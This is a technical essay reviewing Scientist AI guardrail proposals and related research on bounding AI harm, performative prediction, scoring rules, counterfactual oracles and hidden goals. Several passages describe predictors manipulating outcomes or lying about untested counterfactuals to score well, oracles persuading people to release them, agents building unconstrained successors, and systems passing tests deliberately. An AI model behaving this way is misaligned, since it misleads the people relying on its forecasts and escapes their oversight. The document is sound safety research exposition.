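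But such a list makes the true theory's prior tiny. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts at about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. With α that small, the set would contain a vast number of absurd theories. Cohen and colleagues propose collecting data first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior, which usually gives the true theory much more weight. They also admit that setting α requires estimating the true theory's prior, that they have no general advice on how to do this, and that in many realistic settings no theory on the list will be exactly true.

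Another approach is to use hypotheses that specify the environment only in part. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies such hypotheses and compares the learner with the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), agents likewise judge plans by their lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions.

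For the bank, a hypothesis of this kind might be that between 0.1% and 5% of such emails lead to a run. The hypothesis can be true without describing how customers think, but a cautious scaffold would have to use the 5% figure. Bengio and colleagues list a similar idea as an open problem. They would like to base bounds on partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong when they face a dangerous decision.

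### The cost of caution

The bounds limit how far the guardrail can underestimate a risk, but not how far it can overestimate one. Some simple theories fit any amount of past data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. Suppose the bank has never used the word "maintenance" in a subject line. One theory might be that customers ignore all notices until they see that word, and then rush to withdraw their money. This theory fits the bank's records exactly as well as the theory that customers always ignore notices, so the records cannot lower its weight relative to the other theory's. If its weight is 2% of the other theory's, a cautious set with α at 0.009 includes it. The guardrail then blocks every email with "maintenance" in the subject line, so the bank never gets the evidence that would refute the theory.

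Cohen and Hutter turned this problem into a safety feature. Their pessimistic agent, which acts for itself and seeks reward, collects world models, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward among those models. For any event that has never happened, the agent's models include a copy of the true world in which that event cuts all future rewards to zero. Until the event happens, the copy predicts everything as well as the true model, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.

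A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore probably never causes such an event for the first time. The theorem requires that a program can recognise the event within limits on time and memory, but the designers don't have to know how to describe it. This covers more than a guardrail that checks for one harm event H, because it includes disasters nobody thought to write down.

An agent that avoided everything new would be useless, so Cohen and Hutter give their agent a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose actions on its behalf. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin, and heads earns twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more often.

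Cohen and colleagues measured how often an imitator needs help in a simulated travel agency. The imitator learns how an employee picks restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with 531,441 theories of the employee's habits and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. It gives each choice the lowest probability assigned by any theory in the cautious set, and it consults the employee with the remaining probability. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the steps when a client wanted a restaurant, and no client left. In this small example, using an extremely cautious set did little harm because the imitator could ask for help.

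A guardrail could use people in the same way. If an employee approves the maintenance email and no bank run follows, that is strong evidence against the theory about the subject line. This works only if the employee has good judgment, because if the warning is correct, approving the email would cause a real bank run.

Later work has made pessimistic agents simpler. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but which considers a large loss of −L possible. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

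Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). For a million steps, that is on the order of 10,000, ignoring constants that may be large. Cohen and Hutter gave no such rate. If L is large enough, the agent also never causes a given simple event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event.

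The agent is not computable in its exact form, and it avoids beneficial new actions as well as harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without its constraints, and that a mentor might be unable to stop this.

### Computing the bound

A co-author of the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues introduced it on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The co-author expected readers to object that building the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and agreed that it is. The stated goal was "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

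The cautious set makes the calculation even harder. Missing a theory distorts an average only in proportion to that theory's share of the risk, but missing the one theory that predicts disaster can make a worst-case estimate far too low, however small the theory's weight. If that theory has a posterior probability of 0.0001, a sampler needs about 30,000 independent draws for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to search for plausible theories that predict harm, but they have not shown that this works at scale.

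In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests that the guardrail could become safer as computers improve, because more computation brings its estimates closer to the exact posteriors. He sees this as an advantage, since in most accounts of AI risk more powerful systems are more dangerous.

Until then, the agent may exploit errors in the estimates, and Bengio lists correcting for them as an open problem. Such errors can let a harmful action through even when the right theory is in the set. For example, if the network misreads a cleverly worded email, it might put the risk under the rumour theory at 0.004 instead of 0.6. The highest estimate among the bank's three theories is then 0.02, and if its threshold is 5%, the bank sends the email.

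## Predictions that change what they predict

Even when a predictor computes exact posteriors, announcing its forecast can change the outcome. If a newspaper reports that an AI system estimates a 60% chance of a bank run, some readers will withdraw their money because of the report. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true because someone announced it. A forecast can also be self-defeating, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads. Researchers call both kinds performative predictions, a term that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces to the philosophy of language.

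A guardrail has less of this problem than a public forecaster because normally only the scaffold receives its prediction. But the bank may have to share the prediction with a regulator, an employee may leak it, and scientists may query the predictor directly.

### Consistent forecasts

A forecast is consistent if it remains the predictor's answer once the predictor has taken the announcement into account. For a forecast q of the event H, Bengio and colleagues write this condition, in slightly different notation, as

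q = P(H | do(announce q)).

Suppose a newspaper is about to publish the predictor's estimate, q, of the chance of a bank run this week. If q is 10% or less, customers stay calm and the true chance of a run is 5%. If q is 50% or more, they panic and the true chance is 99%. Between 10% and 50%, the true chance rises linearly, as 0.05 + 2.35 × (q − 0.10).

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Consistent? | Expected squared error |
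|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.0475 |
| 0.137 | 0.137 | Yes | 0.118 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | No | 0.298 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.0099 |

The squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a run happens and 0 if not. For a consistent forecast q, the error averages q(1 − q), which shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. A predictor rewarded for realised accuracy would therefore do best by publishing 0.99 and causing the run, even if it had no goals concerning banks. Its record would look excellent, because runs would follow 99% of these forecasts.

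Sometimes no forecast remains correct once it is published. Suppose the central bank lends to the bank whenever the published risk of a run is 20% or more, and the loan cuts the actual risk from 30% to 1%. Any forecast below 20% is wrong because the risk stays at 30%, and any forecast of 20% or more is wrong because the risk falls to 1%. This happens because the risk jumps when the forecast reaches 20%. If the risk changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will remain correct after publication.

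For such cases, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold publish the forecast that comes closest to being consistent. Here that is just under 20%. The central bank doesn't lend at that figure, so the risk stays at 30% and the forecast is off by about 10 percentage points. Publishing 30% would be much safer, though much less accurate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want warnings that turn out false because someone acts on them.

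In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) recommend a separate forecast for each possible response. In the central bank example, the predictor would publish 1% with a loan and 30% without one, and both figures would stay correct whatever the central bank does. Boeken et al. prove that if we know only which variables affect which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response.

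The guardrail's question already has this form, because it is about the risk if the email goes out. The answer normally affects the outcome only by determining whether the email goes out, so the figure of 0.0145 is equally correct whether the scaffold sends the email or blocks it. This no longer holds if a newspaper prints the figure, because customers then react to the number itself.

### Scoring rules

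Conditional forecasts can be correct, but rewarding a predictor for accuracy may not produce correct ones, because outcomes test only the forecast for the response people actually choose. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends everyone to the more predictable Route B, so nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was false.

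The relative blocking rule, which compares an action with silence, would be open to the same manipulation. Suppose that during a panic the risk of a run is 30% if the bank says nothing and 99% if it sends a clumsy email. If the predictor answers correctly, sending the email raises the log-odds by about 5.4, so the scaffold blocks it, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.21. If the predictor falsely puts the risk under silence at 99% too, the rise is zero and the email goes out. The expected error is then 0.0099, and no outcome contradicts the false answer about silence because the bank did not stay silent.

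A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. Ordinary rules such as squared error are "proper", which means that an honest forecast earns the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on how people respond to forecasts, such rules generally stop working. Their explanation splits the error in two. If p is the true chance after the announcement of q, then

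expected squared error = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. Scoring only the second term removes the incentive to favor predictable outcomes. In the newspaper example, all three consistent forecasts would then score equally well, so the forecast that causes the run would do no worse than the one that doesn't. The second term is also hard to estimate, because doing so takes at least two outcomes for each response under the same forecast, and nobody can repeat the same week at the same bank.

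Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether choosing a better ordinary scoring rule would be enough. In their own newspaper example, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are consistent. Under squared error, however, the best forecast is 100%, which leads to a run 94.6% of the time and has an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for either 10% or 90%.

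Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one that gives only the honest forecast the top score when forecasts don't affect outcomes), some situations have a single consistent forecast but another forecast scores better. If the true chances depend on the forecast in a smooth but otherwise random way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring probabilities were an average distance of 0.10 from the true ones.

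Small probabilities, which matter most to a guardrail, are especially vulnerable. Suppose each percentage point in the published forecast adds 0.05 percentage points to the true risk, and a forecast of 0.0145 would match the true risk once published. Announcing zero would lower the true risk only to 0.0138, but it would also lower the expected squared error from 0.0143 to 0.0138, so the predictor would score best by reporting no risk.

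For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the true chance, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. These rules reward accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. If the true chance can move as much as the forecast does, keeping the error within one percentage point makes accuracy near 67% about 4,000 times as important as accuracy near 50%. A network trained this way might predict badly wherever accuracy has little effect on the score. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with such a guarantee is uneven in this way, and that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three outcomes.

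Even the specially built rules favour some consistent forecasts over others. With two outcomes, they favour either the highest or the lowest consistent forecast. Designers could choose a rule that favours the lowest risk of a run, but that would train the predictor to prefer an outcome.

Another option is to make predictors compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) scores several predictors against one another, so that one gains only when another loses. Steering people toward a predictable action then brings no advantage, because it makes the rivals' task easier too. In a toy environment, this training improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that the predictors had already learned. The method requires more than one predictor, and the results don't show how it would work with large networks.

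### Rewarding only unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) change when the predictor gets its reward. Their counterfactual oracle usually receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Since only unread answers can earn a reward, the oracle scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

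In the newspaper example, if the risk without any published forecast is 5%, the oracle answers 0.05. It gains nothing from a panic, because it is rewarded only in cases where its answer cannot cause one.

A prediction of what will happen if nobody reads it may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the network predicted 6 for a company heading for a profit of 6, the company made 7.8, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for public ones. This matters less for a warning, since people usually want to know what will happen if they ignore the danger.

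Training creates a larger problem for a guardrail. An automatic system has to check every answer, so the question "will this treatment work?" is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. For the bank's question about the email, the scaffold would have to send the email in those cases without seeing the forecast. Nobody would want to do this with the most dangerous actions. People also can't safely ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict that they will read the second one's answer.

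*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the model it plans with. No real answers are lost, but the oracle then depends on that model to correctly describe a world where nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. This makes it hard for the oracle to talk someone into releasing it, but it wouldn't prevent the bank run, because the number 99 is enough to cause it.

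### Leaving the choice to audited code

The 2026 design trains the predictor to match the posterior for a fixed dataset, so it does not reward the predictor for how accurate its forecasts turn out to be. Because the predictor treats released answers as interventions, it can estimate separately what would happen if the newspaper printed 5% and if it printed 99%. Each question has one correct answer under the posterior, even when several forecasts are consistent.

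Training must not send any signal from the effects of an answer back to the network that gave it. Otherwise, a training step could reduce the error by moving the true chance toward the forecast instead of moving the forecast toward the true chance. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, find that preventing this leads to consistent forecasts, which match the true chance once they are made. If several forecasts are consistent, the starting point of training can determine which one the network reaches, so the choice among them is arbitrary even though the forecast is honest.

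Bengio and colleagues therefore have the scaffold choose the forecast. It looks for consistent forecasts and selects one by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. In the newspaper example, it would choose 0.05.

This moves the choice of outcome into code that people can read, but someone still controls that choice. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.05 are equally consistent, so checking accuracy afterwards would not expose an operator who bet against the bank and then chose 0.99. Auditors would have to examine the scaffold's selection criteria and the forecasts it rejected.

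The predictor also has to predict how people will react to its announcements, and before its first release there is no direct evidence of this. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is an open question whether what the predictor learns from these situations would carry over to a frightened public.

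### Consequence-invariant training

An older proposal was to build a predictor that ignores the influence of its own answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls this consequence-blindness and finds it hard to define, because an answer can affect its own likelihood in many ways. It is also unclear whether ordinary training would produce such a predictor. The 2026 design restricts the training process instead, and the predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers.

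Informally, training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards or selects a predictor for what its released answers cause. This applies to the objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice between saved versions. Developers may penalise the predictor for misjudging how likely a bank run is after an announcement, but not because its own announcement would cause one.

The formal version uses relabelling. Take two new banks, North and South, and suppose that everything the predictor knows about one also holds for the other, so that a run on either is equally likely. A relabelling σ exchanges the two banks' futures and leaves the past alone. If Q is a predictor, σQ is the predictor with the same answers after the exchange. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

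P(σQ₂ | σQ₁) = P(Q₂ | Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the predictor before and after a training step. Developers who kept the versions whose forecasts protected North would break this rule, because exchanging the labels would change which versions they kept.

Relabelling doesn't change the exact posterior, but it usually changes a partly trained network, because such a network makes mistakes about North that it doesn't make about South. The requirement therefore applies to the training process rather than to every network it produces. Bengio and colleagues say the property is hard to verify from a predictor's behaviour, and they hope to build it into the objective. They argue that rewarding consequences would violate the formal rule, but they leave the exact relation between the two versions to future work.

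In a random walk example, a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Before each step, the system announces the probability of an upward move, and any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop the predictor from steering the counter. It could drive the counter toward 10 by announcing 3/4 when the counter is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above.

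Relabelling rules this out. Up and down are equally likely in the prior, and exchanging them turns position z into −z. A predictor unchanged by the exchange must satisfy

P(up at z) = 1 − P(up at −z).

If the predictor announces 3/4 at position 3, it must announce 1/4 at position −3. It would have to push upward at both positions to reach +10 from any starting position. Any push toward +10 on one side comes with an equal push toward −10 on the other.

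Bengio and colleagues state two limits. The exchange does not stop the predictor from steering toward a target that the exchange leaves in place, so the predictor could still push the counter back toward 0 from both sides. The strength of the protection also depends on how many relabellings move an outcome to separate, equally likely alternatives that the predictor's language can express, and the paper does not analyse this. The second limit seems more serious in practice, because it is hard to name an exact mirror image for a loss of trust in a bank, as one can for a counter.

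Even without such a symmetry, the informal rule removes the direct reward for causing a run. The paper's safety theorem assumes that training does not favour dangerous predictors, and the rule supports that assumption.

### Learning from the effects of earlier answers

Consequence-invariance applies to one training run at a time. Bengio and colleagues allow later runs to use a larger dataset that includes what happened after earlier answers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which released predictions change the environment that supplies the data for retraining.

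The newspaper example shows how this can go wrong even if the predictor isn't rewarded for causing runs. Suppose a service publishes one figure for many similar banks, and each new version predicts the rate of runs that followed the previous figure. If the first figure is 15%, the next ones are about 17%, 21%, 31%, 53% and finally 99%. If the first is 12%, the figure drops to 9.7% and then to 5%. Each version fits its data perfectly, yet a small difference in the first figure determines whether the banks fail.

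The 2026 design partly addresses this. If the records include the published figures, a predictor that treats those figures as interventions can learn how they affect the chance of a run, as well as how often runs happen. But it needs data on the effects of different figures, and a service that has only published 15% has little evidence about what publishing 5% would do.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove that the more predictions change the world, the less can be learned from it. In their worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the data make the predictions look more accurate than they are. They also find that retraining on data distorted by earlier predictions can sometimes improve the learning guarantees.

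Successful warnings distort the data too. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a medical case in which patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Treating them less because of that prediction would have been harmful. Similarly, a guardrail that blocks dangerous emails leaves few recorded runs in which such emails were sent. A later version could predict that they are safe unless the data also record what the guardrail blocked.

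Text about AI can also affect how later AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and further training weakened this effect without removing it. A Scientist AI would receive such documents as communication acts, which should reduce their influence, but nobody has tested this.

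Choosing between versions of a predictor can also bring back the incentive that consequence-invariant training removes. Krueger and colleagues had learners predict two random numbers, and the best guess for each was 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them was a mistake, but it made the other number easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large groups often made this mistake, although accuracy was measured in the same way.

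Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner got the later benefit, largely solved the problem in this test but did not work in a simulated news recommender. In the recommender, selection between learners raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more.

Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between saved versions of a predictor by their errors after release, but customers can still choose between companies' predictors that way. If one company's predictor publishes a 5% chance of a run for banks like this one and a rival's publishes 99%, both will have well-calibrated records, and the rival's will have the smaller squared error. Customers who buy the predictor with the better record would be choosing the one that causes runs.

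## Whether the predictor can have goals of its own

Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for causing a bank run, but networks can develop tendencies that nobody rewarded. If the bank's predictor came to favour some outcomes over others, it might return false risk estimates that allow harmful actions. LawZero first argued from a definition of agency that its predictor would not be an agent. In 2026 it added a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, whether or not the predictor counts as an agent.

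### What makes a system an agent

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and trace it to three properties:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but unable to move, has none, however intelligent they are.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others.

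They define goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry, meaning that the system favours one of two otherwise equal outcomes. A chess program favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers give one class more weight than the other. Suppose the bank's developers gave runs twice the weight of quiet weeks because runs are worse. For the maintenance email, the predictor would then learn to report a risk of about 2.9% instead of 1.45%. The Scientist AI design puts such caution in the threshold, where people can see it, rather than in the predicted probability.

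The paper argues that a system needs all three properties to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one of them should prevent most such dangers. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very few affordances. It can only return probabilities, and since each question has one correct answer, a well-trained predictor has no choice about which answer to give. It also keeps no memory between questions, which Bengio and colleagues consider important because a system has to store a goal somewhere to pursue it.

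A predictor that keeps no memory between questions could still have goals. A chess network that sees only the current board can play to win without remembering its earlier moves, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encode the preference for winning. A predictor's weights also stay the same from one question to the next, so they could encode a goal in the same way.

### Cases that strain the definition

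Critics of the 2025 paper have argued that it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. They use cases like a network that rates chess moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. Students use the network to review old games, so it is a classifier. If someone connects it to a program that always plays the top-rated move, the combination is a strong chess player, even though the network has not changed.

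The example also supports LawZero's design in one respect. If the program played the lowest-rated move instead, the same network would help it lose nearly every game. The preference for winning is in one line of code that anyone can read and reverse, and the Scientist AI design is meant to keep preferences in code like this. Separating the preference from the network does not make the combination of the two harmless, though.

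Language models are a harder case because they predict text written by people who have goals. A model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals under the 2025 definition. It usually gets them when developers later train it to follow instructions and please raters. But Bengio and colleagues concede that even before this training, the model can serve as an agent. A program can put a goal into the prompt, and the model then writes what a person with that goal would probably write. If the program carries out what the model writes, it makes little practical difference that the model was only predicting.

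Scientist AI is supposed to avoid having goals of its own by estimating the probability that a statement is true instead of continuing what someone wrote. If a user asks whether an agent will copy itself to another server, the predictor might return a probability of 0.7, whereas a language model continuing the agent's log might write the copy command.

A predictor becomes more like an agent when someone asks it for a plan. The 2025 paper accepts that this could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking even if the predictor was trained without rewards. Picking the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward, and if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search may find loopholes in them. For example, a bank might ask for the series of messages most likely to stop customers withdrawing money. The best-scoring answer could include a false claim that the government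 guarantees every deposit, even if the predictor has no stake in the bank's survival.

It may be more useful to ask whether a system's answers depend on what people will do with them. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold from 5% to 1%. A predictor that isn't trying to influence the outcome would still return 1.45% for the maintenance email. A system trying to get the email sent could return 1.45% under the old threshold, but would have to return less than 1% under the new one. Testers could try this with any predictor that can infer the threshold, although a system that recognised the test could pass it deliberately.

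How developers train a system affects how likely it is to fail such a test. At one extreme, a company could reward a system over several years for raising the company's share price, through thousands of actions and with constant feedback. At the other, training compares each answer with a fixed target, regardless of the answer's effects. The training of current agents on shorter tasks falls in between. This difference in training is a better defence of Scientist AI than the definition, because it requires only that one kind of training be less likely to produce an agent. The size of the advantage is still unclear, and some of it could disappear if the safer method needs far more computation to reach the same ability.

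### Tools that become agents

The objection that tools turn into agents is much older than Scientist AI. If a tool predicts consequences well, a short program is enough to make an agent out of it. The program proposes actions, asks the predictor about each one, and chooses

the action a with the highest P(goal | do(a)).

As a guardrail, the predictor is used to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. A program can also use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve a goal. If the program adds the result of each action to the next question, the combined system has the memory and awareness of its situation that the predictor lacks. The 2025 paper warns that users could build such a loop by accident as well as on purpose. For example, a bank's marketing department might have a program test 10,000 wordings of an email and send the one most likely to attract deposits,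 which might be one that frightens customers about rival banks.

The guardrail can check the predictor's answers for such uses, but Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties. The check applies only when people use the predictor through its scaffold, and anyone who has the predictor's weights can remove the scaffold.

People can also create an agent by acting on the predictor's answers. If they ask how to cure a cancer and the most promising answer is to build a powerful AI agent, they may build it. The guardrail is supposed to cover this too, since releasing an answer counts as an action, but it does so only if the harm event includes what people do with the answer months later.

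*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns of self-fulfilling predictions, and also that a language model could imitate a harmful AI system. If people ask the model for a text that only an extremely capable author could write, the most probable author may be another AI system. The model would then imitate that system, including any harmful aims it has. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that an ideal predictor can include malicious agents in its theories without being one. If the evidence pointed to such an agent, the predictor's explanations would mention it and its estimates of harm would rise. This answers the worry as long as people ask about facts. The hazard would return if a user got a Scientist AI to do ordinary text prediction, which the design allows in principle.

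Other critics expect a system that never acts to fall behind, because scientists learn about causes by doing experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would teach us, so a scaffold could use it to choose experiments and check them for harm. The 2026 paper allows the scaffold to use search engines, databases and other tools under similar conditions. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, its training should reward it for improving the predictor's fit to the posterior, not for effects in the world. Each of these additions gives the whole system more agency, even if the predictor stays the same.

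### The argument from rarity

In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues examine what a predictor would have to do to cause harm, rather than what an agent is. They compare a difficult, harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack. Finding it reliably takes a search, and a search needs some signal of getting closer, which the training is not supposed to provide.

In this argument, a predictor is dangerous if it would exceed the risk limit for a whole deployment even behind the guardrail. The argument rests on three premises.

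The first premise is that serious harm requires either many false "safe" answers that are consistent with each other or a few extremely large errors. For example, to help one company take control of most of the world's computing power, a predictor would have to approve a long series of steps and keep its other answers consistent with an innocent explanation for them.

The bank's email does not meet this condition, because a single answer that is somewhat too low can let it through. The argument does not cover harms that one modest error can cause, and some of those could be very serious, such as releasing a program that attacks a power grid.

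The second premise is that dangerous predictors are rare among predictors with about the same training loss, a group Bengio and colleagues call a loss band. Training loss measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior overall. Predictors in the same band have about the same total error, but they are wrong about different things.

They illustrate this with a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start, and harming each user takes 100 replies that the predictor wrongly approves. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be

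0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues give this figure only for a sense of scale and warn that the theorem does not assume independence. The theorem instead uses the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors.

An appendix gives a geometric version. A predictor's errors on a million questions can be represented as an arrow in a space with a million dimensions, one for each question. The arrow's length corresponds to the loss, and its direction shows how the errors are spread across the questions. If 10,000 of the questions matter for H and every direction is equally likely, those questions receive 1% of the squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the probability that they receive 2% or more is below 1 in 10^849.

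The third premise is that training does not favour the dangerous predictors within a band. Consequence-invariant training does not directly select for them, but it could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that made them easier to reach through training.

### The theorem

The theorem combines the last two premises. Two numbers describe them:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks' weights are still random.
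- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band, at any step.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

An invented example with three bands shows why:

| Training loss | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training | Share of trained predictors in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 1% |
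| Medium | 5 in a billion | 20 in a billion | 19% |
| Low | 1 in a billion | 10 in a billion | 80% |

Here R_shell is 5 in a billion, from the medium band, and C_bad is 10, from the low band, so the bound is 50 in a billion. The actual probability of a dangerous predictor is the average of the third column weighted by the fourth, or about 12 in a billion. The bound holds because, by definition, no entry in the third column can be more than C_bad × R_shell, so their weighted average can't be either.

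The proof would still hold if C_bad were 200 million, but the bound would then be 1, which every probability satisfies. The formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, so the theorem gives no protection unless both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so nobody can measure the starting share in the low band just by generating random networks and counting.

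The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the premise about training. If the predictor's answers converge to the ideal posterior, and a guardrail based on that posterior would be safe over the whole deployment, then the real system becomes safe in the limit. Nobody can train a predictor forever, so the theorem is meant to extend this result to every earlier step.

The choice between an absolute and a relative blocking rule also matters. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting with networks whose answers are all near 50%, so that false "safe" answers are rare at first. Such a network blocks every action under an absolute threshold, but approves every action under the relative rule because it assigns the same risk to the action and the default. Approving everything then requires no coordination. If this network were guarding a dangerous agent, R_shell could be close to 1. The appendix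 also has a separate bound for each loss band, which would avoid the problem as long as training moves the predictor out of this network's band.

### Many errors with one cause

The chatbot's 10,000 wrong approvals all come from one network, whereas the figure of 10^−20,000 assumes they are independent. A network generalises by treating similar questions alike, so it also tends to repeat its mistakes on them. Suppose a predictor has wrongly learned that people who message a chatbot every day and say it understands them are recovering. It might then approve every step toward dependence, for every user. If one predictor in a million had learned this, the dangerous share would be at least 1 in a million, which is 10^19,994 times the share under independence.

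Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility. Under their definition, a misunderstanding that lines up with H makes a predictor dangerous, so the premises have to cover it. They argue that such misunderstandings should be rare because, like wrong meanings of a statement, they would conflict with the rest of the evidence. They also require training to give a minimum weight to the kinds of questions used in the guardrail, so that errors on those questions raise the loss.

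This answer works well for misunderstandings that affect many well-documented subjects, but less well for slow psychological harm, on which there is little data. Giving safety questions a small minimum weight may not help much. If they make up 1% of the training weight and the predictor is badly wrong on 1% of them, only 0.01% of the weight falls on the errors. Two predictors could then have nearly the same loss even though only one is dangerous.

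According to the appendix, the geometric argument can fail in this way. If the errors that matter for H lie in directions that the loss barely penalises, and many predictors differ in those directions, dangerous predictors may not be rare. Nobody has shown whether these conditions hold in a real network. This seems to be the most serious gap in the argument, because a predictor could be dangerous without having a hidden goal.

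The ideal posterior could even contain the same mistake, if the available data suggested that daily use of the chatbot was healthy. The theorem measures danger relative to the posterior, so in that case the predictor would not count as dangerous.

### Goals that arise inside the network

A network could also learn to pursue a goal even if its training objective doesn't contain one. Researchers call such a network, or the part of it that searches for ways to reach the goal, an inner optimiser. The worry is reasonable because a good predictor has to predict people and AI agents, who make plans, and the simplest way to predict what they will do may be to do some planning itself.

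The 2025 paper gives two reasons to expect that hidden goals would not survive. Because the prior favours short theories, 10 bits of hidden instructions would reduce a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. Computing how to reach a secret goal would also use capacity that the network needs for accurate predictions. Bengio and colleagues say that the threat of hidden goals needs more research. The first reason seems weak if the network can already plan in order to make predictions, since directing that planning at a goal may take few extra bits.

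The 2026 argument does not depend on how the goal arose. A predictor with a hidden goal still has to make the particular errors that let H happen, so it belongs to the same rare set as one that makes them by chance. The argument also answers part of the objection that more capable predictors are more dangerous, because it compares predictors within the same loss band. It depends on whether training favours the dangerous ones among them.

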